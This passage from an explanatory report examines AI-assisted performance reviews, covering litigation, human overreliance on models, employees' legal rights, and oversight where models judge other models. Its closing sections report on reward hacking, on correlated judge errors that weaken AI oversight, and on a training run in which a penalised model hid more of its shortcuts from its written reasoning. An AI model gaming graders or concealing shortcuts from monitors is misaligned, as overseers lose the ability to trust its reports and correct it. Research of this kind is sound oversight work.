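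Accountability requires the reasons for a particular person's selection, and that order demands them. "People made the decisions" does not identify anyone who could give those reasons. Orrick did not treat Meta's account as settled either. *'Wave of the Future'* (Black, 2026) quotes him as writing that discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, would be needed "to test the credibility of Meta's declarants".

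At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to win an order preserving their jobs while their claims proceeded. The evidence so far had not persuaded him that they would probably succeed. Miller (2026) reports in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that Orrick thought the claims probably belonged in arbitration, where the plaintiffs could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs. He did not decide whether AI had selected anyone.

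The plaintiffs had agreed to individual arbitration as a condition of employment, and the process is confidential. Christine Webber, a workers' lawyer not involved in the case, told Wiessner that an employee who proved a system discriminatory would have no way to tell colleagues. An arbitrator could therefore compensate one employee while the same system continued to affect others.

### Do people catch a model's mistakes?

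Even when a manager makes the final decision, it matters how closely he checks the software's output. Overreliance means accepting a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led to a correction. It can come from trusting the machine too much, but *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also be a rational way to save effort.

In their model, a person can accept the AI's answer, which is right with probability P_AI, or work out an answer, which is right with probability P_H and takes effort λ. A right answer earns γ and a wrong one costs β. The person does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

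P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

Suppose a manager's own rating would be right 80% of the time and the tool's 70%. He needs half an hour to go through the evidence, and getting a rating right instead of wrong is worth two hours of his time. He then accepts the tool's rating if its accuracy is above a threshold of 0.80 − 0.5/2 = 0.55, so he accepts it here even though his own would be more accurate. He would go through the evidence only if a right rating were worth more than five hours to him. It may be worth far more than that to the analyst he is rating, but the manager decides whether to check.

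Holstein and colleagues then tested whether changing how people were paid would make them rely on AI less. They recruited 180 people online and showed each up to 30 distorted pictures, along with an AI's guess at what each picture showed and how confident the AI was. Participants could accept the guess or choose one of 16 labels themselves, and had five minutes for the whole set. A third earned 6 pence for each right answer. Another third earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus another 3 pence if they had chosen the label themselves. The rest earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus another 6 pence if they had chosen the label themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

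| Average result | Standard pay | Bonus on every picture | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's guess | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right answers, all pictures | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly made people rely less on the AI, but it is much less certain that either changed their accuracy. Overall accuracy was one percentage point higher with the targeted bonus, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people in each group a difference that small could easily be chance. The gain on pictures where people usually beat the AI was larger, at a quarter of a standard deviation, but it could also easily be chance. The paper reports both as highly significant, apparently because its weighted tests count far more observations than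 there were participants. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly and gave roughly 15 right answers each, compared with 16 under standard pay.

When every picture carried a bonus, participants chose to label a picture themselves and then gave the AI's answer in 45% of cases, compared with 17% under standard pay. Many must have honestly agreed with the AI, but some admitted that they had done it for the money. A manager paid a bonus for disagreeing with a tool could similarly earn it by changing a few words in each draft.

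Employers could not easily copy the targeted bonus either. The researchers could target it because they knew what each picture showed, but nobody has an answer key for a year of claims work. Holstein and colleagues expect the method to be harder to use where quality is subjective or people earn fixed salaries.

Studies of hiring come closer to a manager's task. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess résumés using AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. If an employer improves its tool, managers may therefore check its remaining mistakes less carefully.

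People can also adopt a model's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose among job candidates. Without AI, or with AI that had no racial preference, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they chose its preferred candidates up to 90% of the time.

These people were all judging strangers. A manager who knows the analyst should notice more errors, but he may have little reason to check the details if the draft matches his general impression of her.

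### Who takes the blame?

If managers miss errors this easily, requiring them to approve every rating may protect the employer more than the employee. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect an automated system by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Official and public accounts of both put much of the blame on operators, although the design of the systems had also contributed.

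The manager who approved the analyst's 2 could end up in the same position if the company reprimanded him for overlooking her leave but kept the tool and its settings. But a pilot may have only seconds to understand what the automation has done, whereas the manager had weeks and presumably knew that the analyst had been away. He deserves some of the blame, and so does HR, which chose a setting that penalised leave and then relied on busy managers to notice.

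Ben Green (2022) makes a related argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also concluded that the policies make flawed algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting it.

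Strong evidence supports his claim about people's abilities, but some evidence counts against it. Under standard pay, Holstein's participants accepted the AI's guess on 22% of the pictures where people usually did better, and on 73% of those where the AI usually did better. They were fairly good at choosing when to rely on the AI, perhaps because they could see its confidence. A review tool that presents every sentence in the same assured tone doesn't show a manager how confident it is in each one.

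Green's proposal is also harder to apply to a private company, which does not normally put its software to a public vote. But before an employer counts its managers' approval as a safeguard, it could still have to show that they catch errors. That seems reasonable, since a company can now cite the approval without any evidence that it changes anything.

### Are a person's own reasons any better?

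A fair comparison for these tools is a real manager, who forgets things and does not always report his reasons honestly. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) had people choose between male and female applicants for jobs that are stereotypically male or female, such as police chief. Participants judged the applicants' strengths accurately, but they decided that the job required whatever qualifications the applicant of the preferred gender had. When they had to commit to the criteria before learning anyone's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

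A manager who does the same with his own staff may sincerely believe his reasons. Using a model can't make him more honest, but it can leave a better record than his memory. If the company saves the prompt, the sources, the draft and his edits, an investigator can see whether the analyst's leave was in the material and what he changed. She can also run the tool again with the leave included to see whether the 2 becomes a 3, which isn't possible for a review a manager wrote from memory. The test requires the same version of the model and several runs, since the output can vary.

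Such a record helps an employee only if she or someone acting for her can see it. The Meta plaintiffs' lawyers complain that the company "holds virtually all the relevant information". Collecting more information also exposes employees to more surveillance, though an employer can keep the documents behind a review without recording every keystroke. According to Tilo, the plaintiffs allege that Meta captured keystrokes, screen content and messages across its workforce, and more than 1,000 employees reportedly signed a petition against the programme. Meta reportedly paused it in June after a security incident exposed private conversations and performance data throughout the company.

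### What approval would require

A manager's approval is meaningful only if he has time, the source evidence and the power to disagree. If he needs half an hour to check each review, twelve reviews take six hours. The company has to allow for those hours and subtract them from the time the model saves on writing.

If every claim in the draft links to its source, the manager may be able to check a review in 15 minutes instead of 30. In the earlier example, checking would then be worthwhile if a right rating were worth two and a half hours of his time, instead of five. Links don't show what the draft left out, so he also needs the original comments and a list of information the software didn't have, including periods of leave. He should choose a provisional rating before he reads the draft, as the teaching assistants did in the experiment on homework feedback, so that he can compare his own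 judgement with it.

A manager's power to disagree with a rating depends on how hard it is to disagree. If HR asks for a written explanation when a manager changes a rating, it should also ask for one when the manager accepts a rating. The manager also needs a way to report a bad setting to someone who can change it for everyone. Letting managers change ratings has a risk, because supervisors tend to be generous when pay depends on their ratings. The company should therefore keep the reasons for changes and compare them across managers.

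The company could test whether managers catch the tool's mistakes by inserting a known error into some drafts, such as an invented complaint or a missing period of leave, and removing it before any employee sees the review. If managers catch 6 errors out of 20, their approval stops fewer than a third of such mistakes, and HR should not describe it to the analyst as a safeguard. Counting how often managers change the tool's ratings would be a poor test, because a manager who changes nothing may have an accurate tool or may not be reading, and one who knows that HR is counting can make changes for show.

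## What can an employee demand by law when software helped rate them?

If the claims analyst's manager approves a model's draft of her review and its suggested rating of 2, her employer can say that a person made the decision. That matters because Europe's main rule on automated decisions and one of California's rules apply only when people play no real part in the decision. Newer laws also cover software that advises a person, but several of them have not taken effect yet.

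An employee rated with the help of software may want to know that it was used, get the reasons for her rating, have a person decide it, contest it, and be protected from discrimination. The main laws differ in which of these they grant, who must follow them, and whether they cover software that only drafts or advises.

| Law | Who must comply | Does it cover software that only drafts or advises? | Start |
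|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Makers of the software and employers that use it | Yes if it evaluates people, no if it only polishes a finished review | 2 December 2027 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), rule on automated decisions | Employers that handle personal data | Only if the person's part is a formality or the score largely determines the result | May 2018 |
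| EU Platform Work Directive | Companies that organise work through an app | Yes | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| California civil-rights rules | Employers with five or more employees | Yes | October 2025 |
| California privacy rules | Mostly larger businesses | Not if a person properly reviews the output | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois AI amendment | Nearly all employers in the state | Yes | 1 January 2026 |
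| Colorado SB 26-189 | Makers and employers, with exemptions | Yes if it materially influences the decision | 1 January 2027 |
| US federal discrimination law | Most employers with 15 or more employees | Yes | Long in force |

### The right to be told

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, attaches heavy duties to systems it classes as "high-risk", including those intended to evaluate workers or to decide on promotion and dismissal. Employers may use these systems, but they must first tell the affected workers and their representatives, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, an official online copy of the text. They must also tell each person about whom the system makes or helps make a decision, so the duty applies even when the system only gives advice. The law firm Freshfields thinks it is unclear whether the duty to inform the workforce applies on its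 own or depends on national rules.

A system's class depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, would keep a system in the high-risk class even if its vendor requires a manager's approval. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for an evaluation or improve one a person has finished, but under the draft, a tool that recommends a specific result does more than prepare. A system that profiles people can't be exempt, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work.

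A tool that suggests a rating of 2 for the analyst would therefore be high-risk, but a writing assistant that tidies a promotion report would not be if the manager had already chosen the rating and written the reasons. The Commission also exempts a system that only arranges attendance records that employees entered themselves.

Citi's tool, which gathers material and writes a first draft, falls between these examples. Such a tool would probably count as high-risk, because the manager hasn't yet made an evaluation for it to improve, and a draft that calls an analyst slow already evaluates her. A vendor couldn't avoid the rules by splitting the tool into a harmless search module and a harmless writing module, since the Commission would assess them together.

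The Act's high-risk rules are harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots. A chatbot that its maker didn't intend for evaluating workers isn't high-risk merely because a manager pastes his notes into it. But the Act can treat an employer as the maker if the employer gives a general system a high-risk purpose, which might cover a company that builds its own review tool on a chatbot. It is much less clear what happens when a manager uses ChatGPT on his own initiative, and his employer may never find out.

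These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that evaluate workers. A system already on the EU market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. An insurer could therefore buy a review tool in 2028 that first went on sale in 2026 and not have to give the analyst any of the Act's notices. If the vendor has replaced the language model inside the tool, the analyst could argue that the design has changed significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the system's design stays the same.

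Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI in decisions about promotion, discipline, dismissal or other terms of employment. The law's definition of AI includes systems that produce recommendations or text.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

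The Colorado law applies when software "materially influences" an important decision. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) lists recommendations among the outputs the law covers. The law firm Proskauer advises employers to identify any tools they use for promotion, pay or performance management, and to determine what notices they will have to give.

### The right to reasons

An explanation is useful to the analyst if it tells her what to correct. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* places the duty to explain on whoever used the system, here the employer. The right covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, so she would not have to prove that her manager played no part in the decision. The right applies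 only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on her and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

It is unclear whether an employee can use Article 86 today. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers three sections of a different chapter. But one of those sections contains the rule that makes a system high-risk, so an employer can argue that no system meets the article's main condition until December 2027.

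Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, takes this to mean that an employee must look first to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If an employer makes a significant decision about an employee solely by automated means, the GDPR entitles the employee to meaningful information about the logic involved.

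The EU's Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment found her a poor credit risk. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach the result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

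This approach would suit the analyst well. She would learn almost nothing from "Your rating considered productivity and teamwork," but "With your three months of leave excluded, the tool would have suggested a 3" would show her exactly what went wrong. If the tool is a language model, the employer may need to run it several times to give such an answer honestly.

If a person really made the decision, the GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic may not apply. The analyst can still ask for a copy of her personal data, which the employer must normally provide within a month. The copy could include the suggested rating, the draft and the records behind them, although the employer may remove details that would identify a colleague who commented in confidence.

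The Platform Work Directive gives the clearest right to reasons, but only to people who find work through platforms such as ride-hailing or delivery apps, so it doesn't cover a salaried claims analyst at an insurance company. It applies to systems that make or support decisions. Platforms must explain significant decisions and give written reasons for the most serious ones, such as suspending an account or refusing payment. The directive depends on national laws, which EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to pass.

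### The right to have a person decide

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions made with the person's explicit consent, necessary for a contract, or authorised by national law. Even under the consent and contract exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so the current text may have changed.

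A review that a manager approves may still count as "solely" automated, even though the word seems to exclude it. The Court of Justice narrowed that exclusion in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for her. The agency argued that it only supplied information and the lender decided. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have demanded an explanation from the agency, the only party that had one, because the lender had made the decision.

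The analyst's case differs in that her employer both runs the tool and makes the decision. Even so, if managers changed only 2 of the last 100 ratings the tool suggested, she could argue that the suggestion was the real decision. The company could answer that the tool is usually right. A court would need to know what the managers did before they agreed with the tool.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined that question in April 2023, in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had removed drivers from its app for alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that the staff had played much more than a symbolic part, and treated the removals as automated decisions. It ordered Ola to explain automated systems that included a score for how likely a driver was to commit fraud.

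After these rulings, an employer that relies on human review should expect to describe what the reviewer did, which might be awkward for the analyst's manager. However, the Uber drivers had lost access to their work. A court might not regard a slightly lower bonus as a similarly significant effect, though it would probably take the loss of a whole annual bonus seriously.

California's privacy regulator has written a similar test into its rules. From 1 January 2027, employees of the businesses it regulates will have rights to be notified, to learn how the technology reached a decision and, with exceptions, to opt out. These rights apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces a person's decision. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An employee would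 therefore have these rights if a manager clicked "accept" without reading, but would have none of them if the manager spent half an hour with the evidence.

The AI Act requires employers to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty does not give an employee the right to a fresh decision from someone else. Colorado's law provides for human review and reconsideration, but only in some cases, according to the privacy group EPIC.

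Platform workers again have more protection. Only a person may restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the directive protects the people who oversee these systems from punishment for overriding them. Managers at other companies might also benefit from that protection if they have to write to a director every time they disagree with a tool.

### The right to contest a rating

Having a human make the decision doesn't help an employee much if she has no way to prove the rating wrong. Under the GDPR, she can have inaccurate personal data corrected whether or not a person made the decision. This right works better for factual errors, such as a file credited to the wrong analyst, than for opinions such as "lacks initiative", because an opinion has no correct value she can point to.

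Colorado's law will let people who receive an adverse decision correct inaccurate personal information, but EPIC reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce it. An employee whose employer ignores her request can therefore complain to the attorney general but can't sue under the law. The Platform Work Directive requires a platform to reply in writing within two weeks to a worker's request for review, and to correct the decision if it infringed the worker's rights.

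A computed score can be difficult to correct when employees have no way to check it. The Houston school district, for example, rated teachers partly with software that compared their pupils' test results with results predicted from earlier tests. The software company, SAS, kept its method secret. The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge allowed part of its case to go to trial. He found that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, which a simple data-entry mistake could have made wrong.

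The teachers' scores also depended on one another. Correcting one would have meant running the whole analysis again, which could have changed others. An employer that has a language model rate people in groups may have the same problem. If the analyst's corrected rating puts her above a colleague, that colleague may want to contest his own rating.

The judge rejected the union's other claims, including the argument that the scores were too inaccurate to use. The remaining claim never reached a verdict, because the district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. That claim rested on the constitutional right to due process, which binds government employers, so a teacher at a private school or an analyst at a private insurer could not have made it.

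### Freedom from discrimination

Discrimination law mostly applies the same way whether a person or a model made the decision. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers neutral measures with unequal effects by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this disparate impact. An employee first shows that a particular practice has such an effect. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the employee can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served its purpose with less discrimination.

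For example, if an employer ranks staff by yearly token use and women rank lower because more of them took parental leave, the employer would have to justify not using token use per day worked instead. Other federal laws cover age and disability, with somewhat different tests.

An employee can rarely prove an unequal effect from her own review, because she needs everyone's ratings and the employer has them. The plaintiffs suing Meta complain of the same imbalance. Employees also get less help from the government than they used to. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles workplace complaints, then moved to close its pending ones. The order did not repeal the law, so employees can still sue, but they have to find and pay for the evidence themselves.

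Some states fill part of this gap. The Illinois amendment makes it a civil-rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in the employment decisions the law covers, and employees can complain to a state agency and later go to court. California's civil-rights rules apply existing discrimination law to systems that make employment decisions or help people make them. They also require employers to keep the relevant records for four years, so an employee can ask for them when her complaint reaches court.

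In Colorado, by contrast, a new law dropped the old one's duty to take active steps against algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). General discrimination law still applies there, but an employee has to wait for harm and then prove it. The old law would have required her employer to look for the problem first.

In the EU, equality law likewise forbids neutral criteria that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Employers have had trouble testing for this because data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnicity or health. Regulation 2026/1744 now allows them to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and under strict conditions. Employers that merely use a tool have no obligation under the regulation to test it.

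### Employers' objections

Employers object most often to the cost. EU lawmakers accepted much of this argument when they postponed the high-risk rules, writing that compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one harmonised standard for AI providers had appeared by October 2026. A company can reasonably resist paying for compliance work before it can find out what the rules require.

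The argument is weaker against the simpler rights. An employer can tell employees in one paragraph that a tool suggests ratings. Explaining a rating takes more work, but if a company with 1,000 employees gets 50 requests a year and spends four hours on each, the total is 200 hours, slightly less than one manager spends on evaluation in a year by the estimate Pulakos cites. If an explanation takes much longer than four hours because nobody kept the prompt or the sources, the employer would struggle to defend the rating anyway.

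Trade secrets are a more serious objection, since a vendor could lose its business if every customer's employees could demand its method. Courts have found ways to protect both sides. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice said that a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right to an explanation. The Amsterdam court also refused to let Uber and Ola withhold their explanations on this ground. In Houston, the judge thought the remedy was to stop using the secret scores for such decisions, so SAS could have kept its method secret and lost only that use of it.

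An employee rarely needs to know the vendor's method. The analyst, for example, needs to know that the tool counted 480 files and ignored her leave, and neither fact is the vendor's secret.

Employers also worry that explanations will help employees game the system. This is a real danger when an explanation shows that the model rewards certain phrases. But an employer with such a model has a reason to change the measure anyway, since some employees will discover the phrases on their own and put honest employees at a disadvantage.

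### One lost bonus in three places

Suppose it is December 2026. The tool's draft review and suggested rating of 2 did not account for the analyst's three months of medical leave. Her manager accepted both, and the rating cost her the annual bonus.

**In Germany**, the AI Act's notice and oversight duties don't help her yet. Her best first step is probably to use an older law, the Works Constitution Act. It lets an employee discuss her appraisal with her employer, bring a member of the works council (the staff's elected representatives), inspect her personnel file and add a statement to it. At the same time, she can send a GDPR request for her data and ask to have the missing leave recorded. If the file shows that her manager merely clicked "accept", she can use *SCHUFA* and the Dutch rulings to argue that the decision was automated, and demand an explanation and a new decision by a person.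 A German court would not have to follow the Dutch rulings.

If the company has a works council, the council generally has a say before the employer introduces software that can monitor performance, and the employer needs its consent for general appraisal criteria. The council can therefore challenge the setting that ignores leave for everyone, which the analyst can't easily do alone. She can go to a labour court over her own bonus. If her contract leaves the bonus to the employer's discretion, German civil law requires the employer to use that discretion fairly, and a court can set the amount if the employer doesn't. If her illness amounts to a disability, she may also have a discrimination claim, but she normally has only two months to raise it.

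**In California**, she can ask for the personnel records about her performance, and the employer normally has 30 days to provide them. If the employer is large enough to fall under the state's privacy law, she can also request the personal information it holds about her and correct mistakes in it. The state's new rights concerning automated decisions take effect a few weeks too late to cover this rating. They will cover next year's rating only if her manager's review is as superficial as it was this year.

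California's civil-rights rules already cover the tool, because it helped a person make the decision. If her condition counts as a disability, or the employer penalised her for protected leave, she can complain to the state's Civil Rights Department or sue. Neither route gives her an immediate right to a new rating, but the law requires the employer to have kept the records.

In a state without special rules, an employee has no general right to learn that software helped rate her, to get reasons for the rating or to have a person reconsider it. A private employer may not have to let her see her personnel file. An unfair rating is usually lawful if it isn't discriminatory, unless a contract or union agreement promises a bonus on certain terms.

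Her leave gives her the best argument. Federal law entitles many employees to up to 12 weeks of unpaid medical leave a year and forbids employers to penalize them for taking it. But under the regulations, an employer can refuse a bonus for reaching a set goal if the employee missed the goal because of leave, provided it treats people on comparable leave the same way. The insurer might lawfully refuse her a bonus for closing 600 files, yet break the law by rating her a 2 for slowness when she was actually on leave.

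If her condition is a disability, she can also file a complaint with the EEOC, usually within 180 or 300 days depending on the state. Federal labour law generally protects her right to compare ratings and bonuses with colleagues, which may be her only way to discover that others who took leave also got a 2. She still might not learn that a model suggested her rating unless she sues and her lawyers get to ask.

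## What does this imply for oversight wherever AI carries out evaluation?

The analyst who lost her bonus might have to sue to learn that a model had suggested her rating. AI evaluation can be just as hard to detect in other fields. Language models now review code, comment on scientific papers and score other language models during training. A regulator could also use one to read companies' reports about themselves.

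Suppose an insurance regulator uses a language model to evaluate insurers' reports. Insurers soon learn what earns a good mark and write their reports accordingly, probably with models of their own. The regulator's model reads the reports but not the claims files, and the official in charge reads the model's summaries. If an insurer leaves 200 wrongly refused claims out of its report, the official can't find them in the summary, even if the summary matches the report exactly.

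Workplaces, software projects and AI training have similar arrangements:

| Setting | Who adapts to the judge | What the judge usually reads | What the person in charge usually reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance review | The employee | A self-assessment, comments and records | A draft review and perhaps a suggested rating |
| Code review | The programmer | The proposed code | A short report on the code |
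| AI training | The model in training | The model's answer, sometimes with its reasoning | Average scores and a few examples |

A model can sometimes read more of the work than a person would. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several were impressed that the models had opened the papers' code and found mistakes in it, and one thought a human reviewer would not have done this. An employer or regulator could likewise give a model the original files, but the person in charge would still need to know which ones it had opened.

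### Does AI review save people work?

The best evidence on this comes from GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. A contributor proposes a change, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. In February 2025, GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, which reads a proposed change, comments on it and gives the maintainer a short report. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* compares 689 maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who did not, over two years. The paper uses the same difference-in-differences method as the study of the Chinese company's query quota.

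After adopting the tool, maintainers reviewed about 10% more proposals, with about 14% more comments on each. The number of proposals from people jumped in the first month but later fell below the level in the comparison group. Those proposals also added about 14% fewer lines of code. The number of proposals from bots, most of them simple programs that handle routine updates, kept rising.

The tool may have made individual decisions a little quicker. If Copilot had reviewed a proposal, it was about 4% more likely to be accepted at any given moment when it came from a person, but about 21% less likely when it came from a bot.

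The study counts proposals and comments but not hours, so maintainers may have spent less time overall despite handling more proposals. They also chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have done so because they expected a busy period. Still, the result suggests that AI may not shorten reviews as employers expect. If feedback on a self-assessment takes seconds, employees may submit one every month instead of once a year, and their managers will have twelve times as many to approve.

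People may already be reading too little of what they approve. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 proposals to change the instruction files of AI coding agents. As with the settings of a review tool, one careless line in these files can affect everything the software does afterwards. Nearly 72% of the proposals received no substantive review of the instructions. Among proposals whose author and reviewer could both be identified, AI had written and reviewed 15.6%, and no person had reviewed about a third of those. The 15.6% figure is probably an underestimate, because the study counted AI authorship only when someone had declared it or software had left a marker.

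### When the judges share blind spots

Suppose the insurance company has one model draft the analyst's review, a second score it and a third audit the score. If all three tend to miss the same errors, their agreement is weak evidence that the rating is right, and the company may overestimate how thoroughly it has checked.

The share of errors that gets past both models is the share that the scoring model misses multiplied by the share of those missed errors that the auditing model also misses. If each model misses 20% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of errors get past both. If the auditing model instead misses 80% of the errors that the scoring model missed, 16% get past both.

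*Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges of Unstructured Textual Data* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) examines this kind of agreement in a workplace setting. A survey asked employees to name one thing they wanted senior leaders to know and received more than 13,000 comments. A Claude model condensed them into 70 summaries, each with three themes. Human raters and five models then judged how well each theme's name, description and sample quotation fitted together.

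On a chance-adjusted scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.39 with the humans and 0.48 with each other. The gap is modest, and one pair of models agreed less with each other than any model did with the humans. But when models differed from the humans, they sometimes gave full marks to a theme in which people had noticed a misleading quotation or an incomplete description. The models are old, and it is hard to say whether 0.39 is low without a figure for how well two people agreed with each other.

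A more serious limitation of the study's design is that raters checked whether the parts of a summary fit together, not whether the summary matched the 13,000 comments. A summary that left out the most common complaint could have received full marks from every rater, human or AI.

In a larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

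When a judge model shares an error with the model it evaluates, it will mark that error as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) describes a large Qwen model that judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, with known answers, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges in the study favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An employer therefore can't avoid this favouritism just by choosing a judge from a different brand.

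Newer models still share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared human grades of essays, chatbot replies and other texts with grades from language models and two simpler classifiers. On all seven sets with graded scales, the AI judges agreed with each other more than with the human grades. Language models also repeated 96% of one classifier's most confident errors and 86.5% of the other's, when about half would be expected if the errors were unrelated. More expensive models repeated most of these errors too, and combining several judges' grades was never clearly better than using the best single judge.

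Some of these "errors" may be reasonable opinions. The first classifier made most of its confident errors on texts that the human graders had disagreed about. The graders may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, in which case the models were all working from the same incomplete instructions.

Models can catch many of their own mistakes when asked to check for them. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 pieces of their own code with proven security flaws, and they recognised 70 as unsafe. In the small experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the planted bugs, depending on the model and on how much the reviewer needed to know about the code's purpose.

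This fits what Yang and colleagues found with instruction files. Three widely used AI coding tools raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the 1,962 concerns in a benchmark of human reviews. The human reviewers often objected that an instruction was false, unnecessary or out of date, which a reviewer can't judge without knowing the project. The researchers used the tools' standard review functions, so tools designed to review such files might do better. The tools may also have raised valid concerns that the human reviewers did not.

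If the dates of the analyst's medical leave are missing from the record, a model from another company won't account for the leave either. The insurer would gain more by giving its auditor information that the scoring model lacked, such as the leave calendar, than by buying a second opinion on the same file.

### When the score changes the model

An employee can ignore her score. An analyst, for example, may keep refusing suspicious invoices because she remembers what the last fraud cost, or because her colleagues would think less of her for paying such invoices. She can also complain that the tool ignored her leave, and her employer then learns that the measure is faulty.

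In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model makes many attempts at a task and a grader scores each one. Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader overrates a shortcut, training will tend to produce more of it, even if the model has no intention to cheat. The model will not report the grader's error, so its developers have to find it themselves.

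Developers have some advantages over employers. They can run a model thousands of times on the same task with one detail changed, whereas an employer can't rerun the analyst's year with different incentives. Developers can also go back to an earlier version of the model if training goes wrong.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses training in which an imperfect monitor penalises a model for breaking safety rules. As with the customer service employee's padded records, a violation is worthwhile if the extra reward exceeds the penalty times the chance of detection. But training can also lower that chance by making the model better at avoiding detection. Baum therefore argues that more training can make a model less safe, and that a better monitor helps but does not solve the problem.

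A penalty can hide behaviour without stopping it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in that reasoning, but features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

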